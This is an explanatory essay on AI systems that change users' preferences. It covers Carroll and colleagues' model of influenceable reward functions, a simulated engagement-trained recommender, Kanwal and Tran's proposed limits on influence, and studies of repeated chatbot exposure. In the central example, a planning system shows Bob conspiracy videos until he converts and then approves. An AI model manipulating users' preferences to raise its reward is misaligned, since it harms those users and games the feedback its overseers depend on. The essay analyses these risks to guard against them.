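Suppose a good menu satisfies 70 per cent of people and a poor one 40 per cent, and a particular menu is equally likely to be good or poor. One satisfied user raises the probability that the menu is good from 50 to 64 per cent. The table shows what happens if everyone's satisfaction rises by the same number of standard deviations, assuming that satisfaction follows a bell curve.

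| Rise in satisfaction (d) | Satisfied with a good menu | Satisfied with a poor menu | Probability that the menu is good, after one satisfied user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.26 | 78% | 50% | 61% |
| 0.40 | 82% | 56% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 91% | 71% | 56% |

With the corrected estimates, approval loses only a little of its value as evidence, and perhaps less than the table implies, because the estimates include the fall in liking for the rejected option. Complaints become more informative. Users are twice as likely to be dissatisfied with a poor menu as with a good one if liking does not rise, and about two and a half times as likely if it rises by 0.40.

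The bottom row uses the effect of finality in Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment. If approval rose equally for every menu, a company could still compare menus fairly. But a poor menu that people could not leave would satisfy 71 per cent of them, and a good menu that they could leave would satisfy 70 per cent. The company could not tell from approval which menu was better, and might conclude that locking customers in improves its service. The figure of 0.80 comes from only 29 students, so the real distortion may be much smaller.

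### A model in which the system can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this difficulty into the mathematics that engineers use to train AI systems. In the standard version, a Markov decision process, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the system collects a reward. A fixed formula sets the reward, and the system aims for the largest total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward formula R_θ:

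total reward = Σ R_θ(state, action, next state)

At each step, the designer must decide whether to use the judgement the person had at the start, the one they have now, or the one they will have at the end.

Their example is Bob, who has no interest in conspiracy theories. By his present preferences, showing him a conspiracy video scores −100, but the video turns him into an enthusiast, who scores each later one at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and Bob's preferences at each moment set the score. The total from showing him videos is then −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, and he will approve once converted.

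| Whose preferences set the score | Current practice that comes closest | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Recommenders trained for long-term engagement | Converting Bob pays off after three steps |
| The person's at the end | Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers | Converting Bob pays off at once |
| The person's at the start | Learning someone's preferences, then optimizing for them | The system holds people to wishes they have outgrown |

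Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find fault with all of them. Looking only one step ahead does not help either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later. They propose allowing the system to influence someone only if every version of the person it could produce would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob, but in his case and many others, the only policy it permits is doing nothing.

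They also point out that the scores cannot show whether an influence is bad. A reluctant pupil whose teacher gets her to love the piano would produce the same scores. Elster had reached a similar view about sour grapes, that one usually has to know how a preference arose to judge it.

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), tried penalizing influence instead of forbidding it. It simulated a recommender trained for long-term engagement, which scored 7.49 by the preferences users developed during the simulation and −0.08 by the preferences they started with. With a penalty for moving users away from their initial tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The simulated users tended to adopt whatever preferences the expected menu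 would satisfy most easily, much as Elster's fox did. The simulation is therefore evidence of what a recommender would do to people who adapt in this way, but it doesn't test whether real people adapt as readily.

### Limits on influence

The 2024 model cannot directly represent a person's wish not to be changed, though some people have this wish. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

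Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make wishes of this kind central. They argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often welcome, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model tracks the world (x), the person's preferences (θ) and the person's beliefs (b). It also separates the system's action (a) from the way the system presents it (m), such as the order of a list or the wording of a question:

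(next x, next θ, next b) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

The system works towards an estimate of the person's well-being, within limits:

- It should not set someone's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- The person should not regret the outcome, judged by the preferences they have at the end.
- The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
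- The person's factual errors should not grow.
- When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

The rule about regret relies on approval after the fact, which a converted Bob would give. The limit on how far preferences move is meant to catch such cases, but Kanwal and Tran's version compares average preferences. In the accumulation model, equal numbers of people end up devoted to each of the two options, so the average gap stays at zero and the limit would register no influence. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference in the probabilities of the paths a person's preferences might take, so their definition would include these changes.

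Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave a lot open, including what the baseline should be. They suggest it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also accept that existing preferences can reflect addiction or discrimination, in which case leaving them alone is a poor standard.

### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

Even if all this mathematics is correct, it may not describe much. The corrected effects of choosing are small, and for well-defined options they may be zero. Kanwal and Tran themselves conclude from the psychological literature that choosing changes preferences mostly when those preferences are already weak or uncertain. In the accumulation model, a nudge that shifts the probability of someone's first choice by 10 percentage points shifts that of the second by only one. According to the 2022 paper on recommenders,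 nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

People's views about AI have also been fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. Daily use of AI had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent by 2025, yet 92 per cent agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. But they saw the statement before answering, and the choice blindness experiments found that people tend to defend views they believe they hold. A better test would have had them write a new statement first.

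Unlike an experimenter who offers a single choice, an AI system can arrange every menu for months and adapt each one to the person. A 10-point nudge repeated at every choice moves each choice by at least 10 points, even if choosing does not change preferences. Many of the things these systems recommend, such as music and news, are also more like holidays than lotteries.

There is better evidence that repeated exposure to an AI system matters than that personalization does. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The model had no information about some participants, summaries of earlier conversations with others, and questionnaire-based profiles of the rest. People's sense of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was changed over the five days, mainly with repeated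 exposure and regardless of personalization. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Because every participant had the conversations, the changes over time could partly reflect answering the same questions every day.

In the month-long study by Shi and colleagues, preferences shifted towards AI only when the conversations were personal, so repeated questioning alone cannot explain the shift. People who have had good conversations with a chatbot may reasonably want more of them, so this is not necessarily the kind of influence that Carroll's or Kanwal and Tran's rules are meant to prevent. But the shift did not require people to justify a choice, so small corrected effects of choosing do not guarantee that a system's total influence is small.

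Kanwal and Tran think that simpler models may be enough for systems with slight, passing influence, and that requirements should grow with a system's reach and persistence. Applying that rule requires measuring the influence. A platform could do so by randomizing what it promotes for several months, then asking everyone what they like, including people who ignored the promotions and people who stopped using the service.
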